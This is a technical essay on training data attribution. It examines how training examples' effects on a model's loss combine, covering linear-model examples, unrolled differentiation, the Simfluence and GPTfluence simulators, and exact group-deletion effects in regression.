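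The row with a copy of A shows that no rule based only on the examples' separate effects on the loss can be right for every pair. The copy and B each take the loss from 50 to 28.125 when used alone, but following A with its copy leaves a loss of 19.5, while following A with B leaves 12.5. Multiplying the separate effects gives the same number for both pairs, somewhere between these two losses. To predict the difference, one has to know how much the feature vectors in each pair overlap.

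### A linear model can also produce complementarity

Suppose a model has two parameters, its estimates of the price of a tea and the price of a coffee. Example A gives the price of a tea, example B gives the total price of one of each, and the model is tested on the price of a coffee. The tea estimate starts 10 too low and the coffee estimate 10 too high, so the model's estimate of the total starts out correct.

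Training on A alone changes only the tea estimate, and training on B alone changes nothing because the total is already right. Training on both also changes the coffee estimate. With η = 0.5, a step on A raises the tea estimate by 5, which makes the total 5 too high, and a step on B then lowers both estimates by 2.5. The coffee residual falls from 10 to 7.5 and the test loss from 50 to 28.125. Repeating the two steps eventually brings the test loss to zero, whereas any amount of training on just one of the examples leaves it at 50.

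The interaction term from the matrix product is the whole effect here, and multiplicative influence cannot reproduce it. Multiplicative influence also cannot describe what A does to the total, because a step on A raises the loss on that question from 0 to 12.5, even though A's label is correct, and multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0.

### Many directions at once

When a model has many features, later steps usually remove a smaller fraction of the average test loss than earlier steps do. This is because the error shrinks quickly in some directions and slowly in others, and the fast directions soon contribute little to the loss. The loss therefore doesn't fall exponentially, as it would if every step multiplied it by the same factor.

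Varre and colleagues prove bounds on this slower decline and simulate two noise-free problems with 300 features each. In one, the loss fell in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, until the exponential phase began. In the other, it fell as 1/T^1.75, and reaching the exponential phase would have taken about ten billion steps, but they ran only a million. A loss that falls as 1/T shrinks by about 1% in a step at T = 100 and by 0.01% in a step at T = 10,000. In such a run, an example doesn't change the loss by a fixed amount or multiply it by a fixed factor, even on average, although every step obeys the matrix formula exactly.

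### What label noise changes

If the label of example i is wrong by εᵢ, the step becomes

e → (I − ηφᵢφᵢᵀ) e + ηεᵢφᵢ.

*Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (Défossez and Bach, 2014) analyses this recursion. Each example now multiplies the existing error and adds a term of its own, which later steps shrink.

If the identical examples from the earlier case instead have a label that is 4 too high, and the test loss is measured against the true value, a step changes the residual r to 0.5r + 2. A poorly trained model with a residual of 10 moves to 7, and its loss falls from 50 to 24.5. A better model with a residual of 2 moves to 3, and its loss rises from 2 to 4.5. The same example helps one model and harms the other, and no rescaling of the loss can remove this kind of interaction.

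With noisy labels, the final error is the matrix product applied to e₀ plus a separate term for each label error. If the examples and their order are fixed, the effects of correcting several labels on the model's predictions therefore add exactly, even if the effects of removing the same examples would not.

Défossez and Bach split the excess loss into a bias part, which comes from the starting point, and a variance part, which comes from the noise. If we average the parameters over n steps, the bias falls as 1/n² but the variance falls only as 1/n, so the starting point matters most early on and noise dominates in a long enough run.

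### From linear models to neural networks

"Linear" in all of this means linear in the parameters. The features can be any function of the input, and Varre and colleagues' results extend to infinitely many of them. That makes it possible to apply the same mathematics to a neural network, by replacing its output f with the tangent at the initial parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

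Linearizing a model f around parameters θ₀ gives a linear model in which the feature vector of x is the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀). The overlap between two examples is the dot product of their gradients. This overlap, as a function of the two inputs, is called the neural tangent kernel. With squared loss, a gradient step on example i changes the output on example j by −η times their overlap times the residual on i.

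Under this approximation, the outputs are linear in the parameters, not in the set of training examples, so it does not support additive influence. A network that matches the approximation exactly still has all the interactions described above.

With the loss that classifiers and language models normally use, the overlaps at the start no longer determine the whole run, even when the features are frozen. In a two-class problem, the matrix for each step contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for one of the classes, so the matrices change as the predictions do.

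According to *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025), the tangent stays accurate throughout training as a network's width approaches infinity, but often fails at finite widths. It usually fails because the features change. This happens even in a model with two parameters, u and v, that predicts u × v. Its gradient is (v, u), which gets longer as the parameters grow. Suppose the correct answer is 1, both parameters start at 0.1, and η is 0.5. Two steps on the same example take the loss from 0.490 to 0.478 and then to 0.452, so the second step reduces it by more than twice as much as the first. If the features were frozen, each step would reduce the loss by about 0.010. Two copies of an example are redundant in a linear model, but here they are complementary, because training on the first makes the model more responsive to the second.

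### When fine-tuning stays close to the tangent

The linear approximation is more likely to hold in fine-tuning, where developers continue to train an already capable model on a smaller dataset, because the parameters usually move less. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) claims to prove that the tangent kernel stays stable when pretrained networks, including transformer decoders, are trained further, if they are wide enough. Such a result does not establish whether a particular model is wide enough. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) treats the approximation as proven for infinitely wide networks with random initial parameters and squared loss, and as empirically supported for pretrained language models.

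Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to enforce the linear regime by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. Without the penalty, their bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time. The penalty caps the distance, and a stronger penalty lowers the cap. But their bound on the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearised version still grows with training time, so it guarantees little about very long runs.

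The theory assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the idea under more usual conditions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. When the model judged whether sentences were grammatical, the output gap was 1.47 with no penalty and 1.06 with the strongest one, but it did not fall steadily in between. On sentiment classification, the gap was 2.79 with no penalty, rose to 3.40 with a weak one and fell to 1.71 with the strongest. The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on the first task and 2 on the second.

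I would not read these numbers as showing that ordinary fine-tuning is linear.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also report the divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities, which was 0.54 on sentiment with no penalty. If that is an average per example in natural-log units, it is about the divergence between a 96% and a 50% prediction. They also note that Malladi and colleagues did not always find linear behaviour in earlier fine-tuning experiments.

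Zhang and colleagues found closer agreement when they measured the relative error of a first-order expansion around pretrained parameters. Across four kinds of task, the error ranged from 0.43% for reinforcement learning to 2.40% for modular arithmetic. Yet on modular arithmetic and CIFAR-10, a surrogate that allows interactions between training tasks fitted the results much better than an additive one. Evidently, a first-order expansion in the parameters can be accurate even when the effects of the training data are not additive.

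### Unrolled differentiation

For networks that leave the linear regime, one can still follow the effect of an example through the run. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compare a run with a counterfactual run that skips example j. With one example per step, the two runs first differ by the missing step, ηg_j, where g_j is the gradient on j. Every later step then multiplies the difference by its own matrix:

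change in final parameters ≈ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{k+1}) ηg_j.

Here k is the step that used j, and H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the example used at step t. For a linear model with squared loss, H_t is φ_tφ_tᵀ and the formula is exact. For a neural network it is approximate, because the Hessians come from the original run and would differ without j. The error bound that Hara and colleagues prove for non-convex losses grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

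This method, unrolled differentiation, is expensive because a direct implementation needs the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no exact application to a model with more than 300,000 parameters, though MAGIC has since differentiated through the training of much larger ones. Their own method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. A segment of K steps with average Hessian H then has the matrix

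(I − ηH)^K ≈ exp(−ηKH).

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, a parameter change along a direction of curvature 1 shrinks to 0.005% of its original size by the end of the segment, while a change along a direction of curvature 0.001 keeps 99% of its size. A single decay factor per example cannot describe this, because training erases an early example's effect in some directions and preserves it in others.

In the same calculation, an influence function divides the gradient by the curvature, so it multiplies the component in the flat direction by 1,000. SOURCE multiplies it by only about 10, because 100 steps of size 0.1 cannot move the parameters any further. The difference disappears when training lasts long enough. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions in the limit, without assuming a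 convex loss. The proof does assume that the step sizes shrink and the run stays bounded.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with up to 120 million parameters. Using a single training run, it ranked the effects of random subsets more accurately than influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. It also outperformed them on networks trained for only three epochs (passes through the data), where influence functions fell behind TracIn. An older method, Hydra, sets all the Hessians to zero. This replaces every later step matrix with the identity, so each example's push persists unchanged. In the comparison by Bae and colleagues, an accurate Hessian was important for good attribution, which suggests that later steps substantially alter the effects of earlier examples.

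But SOURCE still estimates a group's effect by adding up individual scores, and keeping the product of matrices does not correct the resulting error. In the case of identical examples, the final residual is 2.5. Unrolled differentiation correctly predicts that removing either example raises it by 2.5, since the remaining step starts from a larger residual and partly compensates for the missing one. Adding the two predictions gives a rise of 5, but removing both examples raises the residual by 7.5 because no step remains to compensate.

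## Simulators that learn an additive and a multiplicative effect for each example

In 2023, Guu and colleagues introduced Simfluence, which is much simpler than unrolled differentiation and lets effects multiply. It tracks only the test loss, not the parameters, and uses past training runs to learn how each training example changes that loss. The result is a training run simulator. The user enters the test loss before training and the examples for each step, and the simulator predicts the test loss after every step. This takes milliseconds, so the user can check what would happen if a group of examples were missing, came later or appeared ten times.

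### The equation and how to fit it

The simulator predicts the loss after step t from the loss before it:

L_t = α(c_t) · L_{t−1} + β(c_t).

Here c_t is the batch of examples used at step t. Each training example i has a multiplicative parameter A_i and an additive parameter B_i. The factor α(c_t) is the sum of the A_i in the batch, and β(c_t) is the sum of the B_i. For example, if α is 0.5 and β is −2.1, the step halves the loss and then lowers it by another 2.1. With n training examples, the simulator needs a separate set of 2n parameters for each test example whose loss it predicts.

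In the simplest case, each training step uses one example. For all the steps in past runs that used example i, the loss after the step can be plotted against the loss before it. The best-fitting straight line has slope A_i and intercept B_i. The slope is 1 if the influence is purely additive, and the intercept is 0 if it is purely multiplicative. Two steps are enough to determine the line if they start from different losses. For example, if an example took the loss from 8 to 5 in one step and from 4 to 3 in another, then A = 0.5 and B = 1.

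With larger batches, the examples' effects overlap and one has to fit all 2n parameters together. Guu and colleagues did this with ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (L_t − α(c_t) L_{t−1} − β(c_t))² + λ Σ (A_i² + B_i²).

The first sum runs over the observed steps. The second penalizes large parameters, with a strength λ that the analyst chooses. The problem has an exact solution, and computing it requires only a record of the batches and losses, not the model's gradients or parameters.

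The fit uses the true loss before each step, but a simulation starts from the initial loss and then uses each predicted loss to compute the next. Errors can therefore build up, especially if a multiplicative factor exceeds 1.

### What the equation implies

Suppose each step uses one example, and A is not 1. The equation then has the equivalent form

L_t − f = A (L_{t−1} − f), with f = B / (1 − A).

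If A is between 0 and 1, the example moves the current loss a fixed fraction of the way to f. We can call f the example's floor, although a loss that starts below f rises towards it. The example with A = 0.5 and B = 1 has a floor of 2, so it lowers a loss of 8 to 5 but raises a loss of 1 to 1.5. The combined equation can therefore represent reversals, which neither additive nor multiplicative influence can represent alone.

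The linear model with noisy labels gives one reason to expect an equation of this form. Suppose a step halves the test residual r and adds half of the label error ε. The new loss is (r/2 + ε/2)²/2. If the label errors have mean zero and variance σ², the average new loss is L/4 + σ²/8, where L is the old loss. The multiplicative factor of 1/4 comes from learning, and the additive term σ²/8 comes from label noise.

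The order of two examples matters only if their floors differ. If example 1 comes before example 2, the final loss exceeds that of the reverse order by

(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)(f₂ − f₁).

If two examples both have A = 0.5, but one has B = 0 and the other has B = 1, their floors are 0 and 2. An initial loss of 8 falls to 4 and then 3 if the example with the lower floor comes first, and to 5 and then 2.5 if it comes last. The two orders give final losses that differ by 0.5 whatever the initial loss, and every later step multiplies this difference by that step's factor. If influence is purely multiplicative, all floors are zero, so the order makes no difference.

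Guu and colleagues introduced the multiplicative factor partly to represent redundancy. For two examples in separate steps, the additive contrast equals (1 − A₂) times the drop in loss that example 1 causes alone. Two helpful examples are therefore always redundant if their factors lie between 0 and 1. But the amount of redundancy doesn't depend on how similar the examples are, because the current loss is the only information the simulator carries over from earlier steps. In the earlier linear example, a step on A reduces the loss from 28.125 to 19.5 if the previous step used a copy of A, but to 12.5 if it used B. The simulator has to predict the same loss in both cases.

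They acknowledge that the simulator cannot represent complementary facts, such as that Paris is in France and that France is in Europe. The equation does allow some complementarity if the multiplicative factor A exceeds 1. An example with A = 1.5 and B = −5 lowers a loss of 8 by 1 and a loss of 4 by 3. But such an example would help more after anything that lowers the loss, whereas the fact about France helps specifically with the fact about Paris.

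Within a batch, effects still add. The contribution of example i is A_i L_{t−1} + B_i, whatever the rest of the batch contains, so two near-duplicates count in full if they land in the same batch. A different measure of influence makes the missing term visible. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures how far an example moves the parameters towards their final values. If Δ_k is the update from example k, Δ the whole batch's update, θ the current parameters and θ* the final ones, the example's share is

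2Δ_k · (θ* − θ) − Δ_k · Δ.

The last term includes the overlap between example k and every other example in the batch. It reduces the shares of examples whose updates point in the same direction. The overlaps are zero if the updates are orthogonal.

Because α is a sum, the parameters also depend on the batch size. In a batch of four, examples that have no effect have A = 0.25 each. With the same parameters, a batch of eight such examples would have α = 2, and the predicted loss would double at every step. Averaging the parameters over the batch would avoid this.

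### TracIn and influence functions as additive simulators

Guu and colleagues also fitted two restricted versions. The additive-only version fixes α at 1, and the multiplicative-only version fixes β at 0.

They showed that older attribution methods correspond to the additive-only version. With one example per step and no penalty, the best value of B_i is the average change in loss over the steps that used example i. TracIn adds up the drops in loss over those steps instead of averaging them. If every example appears equally often, its scores are therefore proportional to the B_i, apart from the sign. The checkpoint version of TracIn fits the same model to gradient-based estimates of these drops. Influence functions use one such estimate, for a hypothetical step at the end of training with the gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian.

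The proofs address how to compute the scores but not what they should be used for. An influence function estimates the effect of retraining without an example, while the simulator applies B_i every time the example appears. A poor simulation from influence function scores would therefore be weak evidence about how accurately they estimate the effect of removing an example. In their experiments, Guu and colleagues compared Simfluence only with TracIn.

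### Results in seven settings

The experiments simulated the fine-tuning of two language models, T0 with 3 billion parameters and a version of T5. Some runs updated the full model, and others used IA3, which updates only a small number of parameters. The three tasks were COPA, in which the model chooses the more plausible of two sentences; RTE, in which it judges whether one text implies another; and Winogrande, in which it works out what a pronoun refers to.

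For COPA and RTE, each run used 64 examples from a pool of 100 and lasted four epochs. For Winogrande, each run used 1,024 examples from a pool of 1,536 and lasted one and a half epochs. With batches of four, each run took 64 steps for COPA and RTE and 384 for Winogrande. Guu and colleagues performed 32 runs in each setting, using 20 to fit the simulators, 2 to choose the penalty λ, and 10 to test the predictions.

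The table gives the mean squared error over all steps, with its standard deviation, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses across test examples.

| Task | Model and tuning | Error, additive only | Error, multiplicative only | Error, combined | Rank correlation (additive, multiplicative, combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | T0, full | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 1.58 ± 4.27 | 0.27 ± 0.43 | 0.28, 0.63, 0.63 |
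| COPA | T5, full | 0.80 ± 0.22 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.18 ± 0.11 | 0.37, 0.67, 0.57 |
| COPA | T0, IA3 | 2.51 ± 0.49 | 1.56 ± 0.47 | 1.50 ± 0.49 | 0.79, 0.76, 0.89 |
| RTE | T0, full | 7.39 ± 7.70 | 6.82 ± 5.06 | 6.71 ± 14.76 | 0.45, 0.61, 0.81 |
| RTE | T5, full | 14.53 ± 8.21 | 2.87 ± 3.14 | 2.29 ± 2.58 | 0.12, 0.09, 0.40 |
| RTE | T0, IA3 | 3.10 ± 3.16 | 5.82 ± 14.31 | 0.82 ± 1.22 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.89 |
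| Winogrande | T5, full | 7.06 ± 1.96 | 1.50 ± 0.40 | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0.26, 0.34, 0.38 |

The combined model had the lowest error in all seven settings. The multiplicative-only version had lower error than the additive-only version in five settings and higher error in two. Guu and colleagues concluded that both kinds of influence matter and that their relative importance may depend on the task.

Several of the differences are small compared with the spreads. The two wins for the additive-only version look especially uncertain. For COPA with full tuning of T0, the multiplicative-only version had a mean error of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 4.27. If that is the spread over the ten test runs, a single run must account for most of the mean. For example, nine runs with errors of about 0.2 and one with an error of about 14 would fit. The multiplicative-only version would then have done better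 than the additive-only version in a typical run. The other win, for RTE with IA3, has the same pattern. Multiplication can easily produce such large errors, since a factor of 1.05 per step compounds to about 23 over 64 steps.

The combined model had the highest rank correlation in five settings. It nearly tied with the multiplicative-only version on COPA with full tuning of T0 (0.628 against 0.629), and was clearly worse with T5 (0.565 against 0.672). The additive-only version ranked the test examples better than the multiplicative-only version in two settings, COPA with IA3 and RTE with T5. These are not the two settings in which it had the lower error.

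Guu and colleagues compared their simulators with the checkpoint version of TracIn using T0 with IA3. On COPA, TracIn's error was 5.79 even when it used every step and they rescaled its predictions by the factor that best fitted the true losses. The additive-only simulator, which uses measured losses instead of gradients, reduced the error to 2.51, and the combined model reduced it to 1.50. Most of the improvement over TracIn on this task therefore came from measuring losses. On RTE, the errors were 3.73, 3.10 and 0.82 in the same order, so most of the improvement came from allowing effects to multiply.

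These results don't include a comparison with a simple baseline, which predicts that the loss on each test example will follow its average path in the 20 earlier runs. The baseline ignores which training examples a run contains, but runs in the same setting probably resemble one another, since two random sets of 64 examples from a pool of 100 share about 41 on average. Without the baseline's error, we cannot tell how much of the simulator's accuracy depends on knowing which examples are in each run.

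### Does the fit measure multiplicative influence?

A low error for the combined model does not establish that individual examples multiply the loss. One reason, as Guu and colleagues note, is that the two effects cannot be distinguished when the loss is constant. If the loss stays at 2, an example with A = 1 and B = 0 fits perfectly, and so does one with A = 0 and B = 2.

The ridge penalty still determines which of such fits the simulator learns. If the loss stays at L, with one example per step and a very weak penalty, the result is A = L²/(L² + 1) and B = L/(L² + 1). At a loss of 2, an example that has no effect gets A = 0.8 and B = 0.4, as if it removed a fifth of the loss and then added the same amount back. At a loss of 10, it gets A = 0.99 and B = 0.10. The apparent mix of multiplicative and additive influence here depends only on the size of the loss.

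The penalty also affects the two parameters differently. It pulls both towards 0, but B = 0 means no additive effect, whereas A = 0 at batch size 1 means that the example removes all of the existing loss. A penalty on the distance between A and 1 (or 1/4 in batches of four) would pull towards no effect instead. Suppose an example has no effect, the multiplicative-only version is fitted to 20 observations of it at a loss of 2, and λ is 1. The fitted A is then 80/81, or about 0.988, and 64 such steps would leave only 45% of the loss. Choosing λ on separate runs should limit this error, although each setting had only two such runs. The additive-only and multiplicative-only versions therefore differ in which effect their penalties favour as well as in how they combine effects.

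A more basic objection is that the loss may return to its usual level after a spike whichever examples come next. Guu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and the argument here is based on their equation, not on an experiment. Suppose no training example affects the test loss, which just fluctuates around 3. If a tenth of any deviation dies out at each step, every example gets A = 0.9 and B = 0.3 at batch size 1. The combined model would describe this loss well, but the additive-only version could not bring the loss back to 3, and the multiplicative-only version could only shrink it towards 0 or let it grow. The combined model would therefore fit best, even though no example has any influence.

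That extreme case can't be the whole explanation. The simulator often predicted spikes in held-out runs at the right steps, and for that it needed to know which examples cause them. But this requires individual effects of some kind, not individual multiplicative effects. A suitable control would have a single shared factor a and an individual additive effect for each example:

L_t = a · L_{t−1} + β(c_t).

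This model has n + 1 parameters instead of 2n. Over a run of T steps it predicts a final loss of

a^T L₀ + Σ a^(T−t) β(c_t).

An example's effect now depends on when it appears, but not on which other examples appear. If the number of steps and the positions of the examples are fixed, the effects add. The case for interactions between particular examples therefore depends on whether their factors differ. Guu and colleagues report no control with one shared factor, and their two restricted versions don't show whether the factors differ, because one has no recovery and the other has no additive effects.

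More recent work gives some evidence that early effects fade, as both individual and shared factors predict. An additive-only simulator would instead keep the effect of a single exposure unchanged to the end of training. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters in matched pairs that differed in one passage, which appeared once at step 200 of 9,536. They compared two fluent passages. Fifty steps later, models that had seen the first passage had a loss on it 0.039 lower than models that had seen the second. For the second passage, the corresponding difference was 0.044. Both differences had the same sign for all eight random seeds. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect either difference. For the first passage they could have expected to detect a difference of 0.025, so its effect had probably shrunk. For the second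 the threshold was 0.079, which is larger than the original effect, so that result doesn't show whether the effect shrank.

Fading can also be much the same for all examples. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) examines a finished model's loss on each of its training batches. Even with randomly drawn batches, the model does worse on early ones than on later ones, because its parameters have moved further since. It does about as well on the forgotten batches as on text it has never seen. Random batches do not differ systematically in content, so their position in training must explain the pattern, as it would with a factor shared by all examples.

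The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is another possible confounder. Developers often lower it during training, while the loss is also falling. Steps then have smaller effects when the loss is lower, which looks like multiplicative influence even if each example lowers the loss by a fixed amount per unit of learning rate. Guu and colleagues list the simulator's lack of a learning rate input among its simplifications.

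### Predicting the effects of new examples

Simfluence can't simulate a run that contains a new training example, because it has no parameters for that example. Guu and colleagues suggested computing the parameters from the examples' content. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this in a simulator called GPTfluence. A small pretrained language model encodes each training and test example as a vector. Learned matrices transform the two vectors, and the inner product of the results gives A for that pair of examples. A second set of matrices gives B in the same way. The encoder stays fixed, while the simulator's other 11.4 million parameters are trained on past runs. The simulator can therefore apply what it learns from one example to others with similar content.

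GPTfluence can also take several past losses into account:

L_t = α₁(c_t) L_{t−1} + … + α_m(c_t) L_{t−m} + β(c_t).

The main results use m = 1, which gives the Simfluence equation. Using more past losses made little difference. When Chai and colleagues raised m from 1 to 10, the error on RTE stayed at about 0.036, although the rank correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.79. On WebNLG, where the model turns structured data into text, the error stayed between 0.010 and 0.012. Even ten past losses do not show which examples the model has seen, so these results are weak evidence about how much a record of those examples would help.

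Chai and colleagues collected more than 350 training runs of Pythia language models at six sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The table shows average results over five tasks after training on a mixture of tasks with written instructions. The TracIn column uses every step.

| Model size | Error, TracIn | Error, Simfluence | Error, GPTfluence | Rank correlation (TracIn, Simfluence, GPTfluence) |
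|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.42, 0.78, 0.86 |
| 1 billion | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.45, 0.74, 0.90 |
| 2.8 billion | 2.34 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.71, 0.88, 0.98 |

GPTfluence did best at all three sizes. At 410 million parameters, TracIn had a lower mean squared error than Simfluence, even though TracIn is purely additive. Simfluence had the lower mean absolute error, 0.36 against 0.43, so a few large errors probably account for its higher squared error. TracIn also had the lower squared error on German–English translation at 2.8 billion parameters, 0.001 against 0.063. An error as small as 0.001 suggests the losses barely changed, which would leave little information for separating A from B.

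GPTfluence had a smaller advantage when Chai and colleagues fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter model on one task at a time. Its average error was 0.015, against 0.026 for Simfluence, and the rank correlations were almost equal at 0.933 and 0.931. In this comparison they fitted Simfluence by gradient descent with early stopping, although the ridge problem has an exact solution. Part of the gap may therefore come from the fitting procedure.

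Both simulators use the same equation when m = 1, so the gap between them is evidence that computing parameters from content helps, but not evidence about whether influence is additive or multiplicative. The ablations by Chai and colleagues vary the encoder, the number of past losses and the spacing of checkpoints, but always keep both the additive and multiplicative effects. Their runs also used a steadily falling learning rate, so the confounding described above applies to them.

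GPTfluence can make predictions for new examples, but their quality varied a lot. On RTE with fine-tuning, the error was 0.036 and the rank correlation 0.75 when the simulator had seen all the examples. With new training examples, the error rose to 0.35, but the rank correlation improved to 0.91. With new test examples, the error was also 0.35 and the rank correlation fell to −0.02. On WebNLG, the correlations were 0.89 with new training examples and 0.12 with new test examples. Chai and colleagues describe the generalisation as robust, which is hard to reconcile with correlations near zero.

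These numbers also reinforce the concern about the missing comparison with average past runs. The simulator could rank familiar test examples by their final loss even when every training example was new to it. Much of this ranking may reflect which test examples usually end with a high loss rather than the influence of particular training examples.

To test whether the learned factors identify mislabelled data, Chai and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a sentiment dataset and ranked the examples by the factor that GPTfluence assigned to each example's effect on itself. The ranking found mislabelled examples about as well as random selection and slightly less well than TracIn. But correcting labels in that order gave higher test accuracy than correcting them in random order or in TracIn's order, particularly when only a small part of the data had been checked. The individual factors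 may therefore contain some useful information, but evidently little about whether a label is correct.

### Simulating the parameters instead of the loss

A later method restores the parameters that Simfluence leaves out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, estimate the outcome of training on the same batches in a new order without retraining. They first perform a reference run and save the parameters θ_t after every step. For each saved θ_t and each batch b, they compute the update Γ(θ_t, b) that the batch would cause there and the derivative ∇Γ(θ_t, b), which describes how that update changes with the parameters. If γ_t are the parameters under the new order and η is the learning rate, the next step is

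γ_{t+1} = γ_t − η [Γ(θ_t, b) + ∇Γ(θ_t, b)(γ_t − θ_t)].

Each batch again has an additive and a multiplicative effect, but these act on the parameters instead of the test loss. The simulation can therefore distinguish two models that have the same loss but have learned different things, which Simfluence cannot do. However, the effects are for whole batches rather than single examples, and the approximation gets worse as the new run moves away from the reference run.

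Yang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 636 million parameters, using ten random orders for each of six batch counts between 8 and 256. They compared its errors with those of a random guess between the best and worst actual results. The method reduced the error by 20% to 56%, and a version with second-order terms reduced it by 22% to 59%. This baseline is easy to beat, because always guessing the midpoint of that range would reduce the error by 25% if the results are evenly spread. Each version did worse than that for two of the six batch counts.

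The method also takes a lot of compute for long runs because it needs an update for every combination of checkpoint and batch. 256 batches give 65,536 combinations, and 100,000 batches would give ten billion. The method is useful for trying many orders of a fairly small number of batches. Yang and colleagues report that it was up to 133 times as fast per order as retraining.

Many other recent predictors of training runs use the early part of a loss curve, the numerical settings of a run or other signals from training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) surveys such predictors and tests whether a run's written description and code improve the forecast. These forecasts can help a developer decide which runs to stop early, but a predictor that never receives the sequence of training examples cannot estimate how the effect of one example depends on another.

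## Groups of similar examples: how far sums go wrong and how they are corrected

A simulator needs records of many past runs, while an influence function needs only one trained model. But an influence function estimates a group's effect by summing individual scores, and findings about these sums can look contradictory. Koh and colleagues found that the sums usually underestimate the effect of removing a group of training examples, but pointed out that the sums tend to overestimate the effect of adding one.

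As explained earlier, redundancy produces both errors. If A and B are fully redundant, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both eliminates all their benefit.

Real examples are rarely fully redundant, so the practical question is how large the error gets when they are merely similar.

### Deleting a group from a linear regression

For a linear model fitted by least squares, there is an exact answer. Let X be a matrix with one row of features per training example, and let r be the residuals (prediction minus label). If someone deletes a group S and refits the model, the parameters change by

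(XᵀX)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ (I − H_SS)⁻¹ r_S.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) uses this formula to study how sums of influence scores fail. X_S and r_S are the group's rows and residuals, and H_SS = X_S (XᵀX)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ. (This H is not the Hessian in the earlier formulas.) Each diagonal entry of H_SS is an example's leverage, which is how much the model's prediction on that example rises if its label rises by 1. Each off-diagonal entry is the cross-leverage of two examples, which is how much the prediction on one rises if the other's label rises by 1.

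Leaving out the factor (I − H_SS)⁻¹ gives the usual sum of influence scores. Keeping the factor but using only the diagonal of H_SS gives the sum of the exact effects of deleting each example alone. The interaction therefore comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries, at least for the model's predictions, which are linear in the parameters.

Multiplying the original model's residuals r_S by the missing factor (I − H_SS)⁻¹ gives the refitted model's residuals on the deleted examples. The usual sum uses the original residuals instead, which are generally too small for similar examples because training on them has already pulled the predictions towards the group's labels.

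Suppose the group consists of two identical examples, each with a residual of 1. The table gives the change in a prediction as a multiple of one copy's first-order score.

| Leverage of each copy | First-order sum | Sum of exact single deletions | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3.33 | 10 |

If two copies of an example each have a leverage of 0.4, deleting the first changes the prediction by 1.67 and deleting the second changes it by a further 8.33. The first deletion has less effect because the remaining copy still constrains the fit. For c copies, each with leverage h, Hu and colleagues show that deleting all of them changes the prediction by c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times as much as deleting one. This ratio grows without bound as h approaches 1/c, where no other example constrains the fit in the copies' direction.

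The calculation for adding examples is similar but uses (I + H_SS)⁻¹, with a plus sign in place of the minus, and H_SS is computed from the data before the addition. If the entries of H_SS are again 0.4, adding both copies changes the prediction by 1.11, while the sum of exact single additions is 1.43 and the first-order sum is still 2. Both sums therefore underestimate the effect of removing the two copies and overestimate the effect of adding them. The underestimate is much worse because removal divides by 1 − 0.8, which is close to zero, while addition divides by 1 + 0.8.

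Without regularisation, leverages add up to the number of features, so the average leverage is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With 100 features and 100,000 examples, the average is 0.001, and a pair of duplicates makes the sum only slightly inaccurate. The average leverage is large when a model has almost as many features as examples, though regularisation reduces it.

Hu and colleagues call the effect of duplicates amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which deleting a group has less effect than deleting part of it. Suppose two examples each have a residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.4, their cross-leverage is −0.3, and their first-order scores for a prediction are 1 and 0.1. Deleting the first alone raises the prediction by 1.67, and deleting the second alone raises it by 0.17, but deleting both raises it by only 1.22. So once the first is gone, deleting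 the second lowers the prediction.

### Masking and the search for influential groups

Statisticians have long known that one outlier can hide the effect of another, a problem they call masking. In the example with leverage 0.4, the two copies have residuals of 1, but a model fitted without them has residuals of 5 on both, because the copies pull the fit 80% of the way towards their own labels. An analyst who looks for large residuals, or deletes one example at a time, might overlook both.

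Masking matters most when someone is searching for an influential group. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes a microcredit trial with over 16,500 households. Dropping 15 of them gave a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Checking every group of 16 would take over 10⁴⁶ years at one second per group, so analysts use shortcuts, most commonly scoring each example separately and taking those with the highest scores.

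Hu and colleagues proved that this can fail even in linear regression. One reason is that first-order scores leave out leverage, so they can rank even single examples wrongly. The exact effect of deleting one example is its score divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, so the correction is largest for the most unusual examples. Correcting every score for leverage still leaves the errors from amplification and cancellation.

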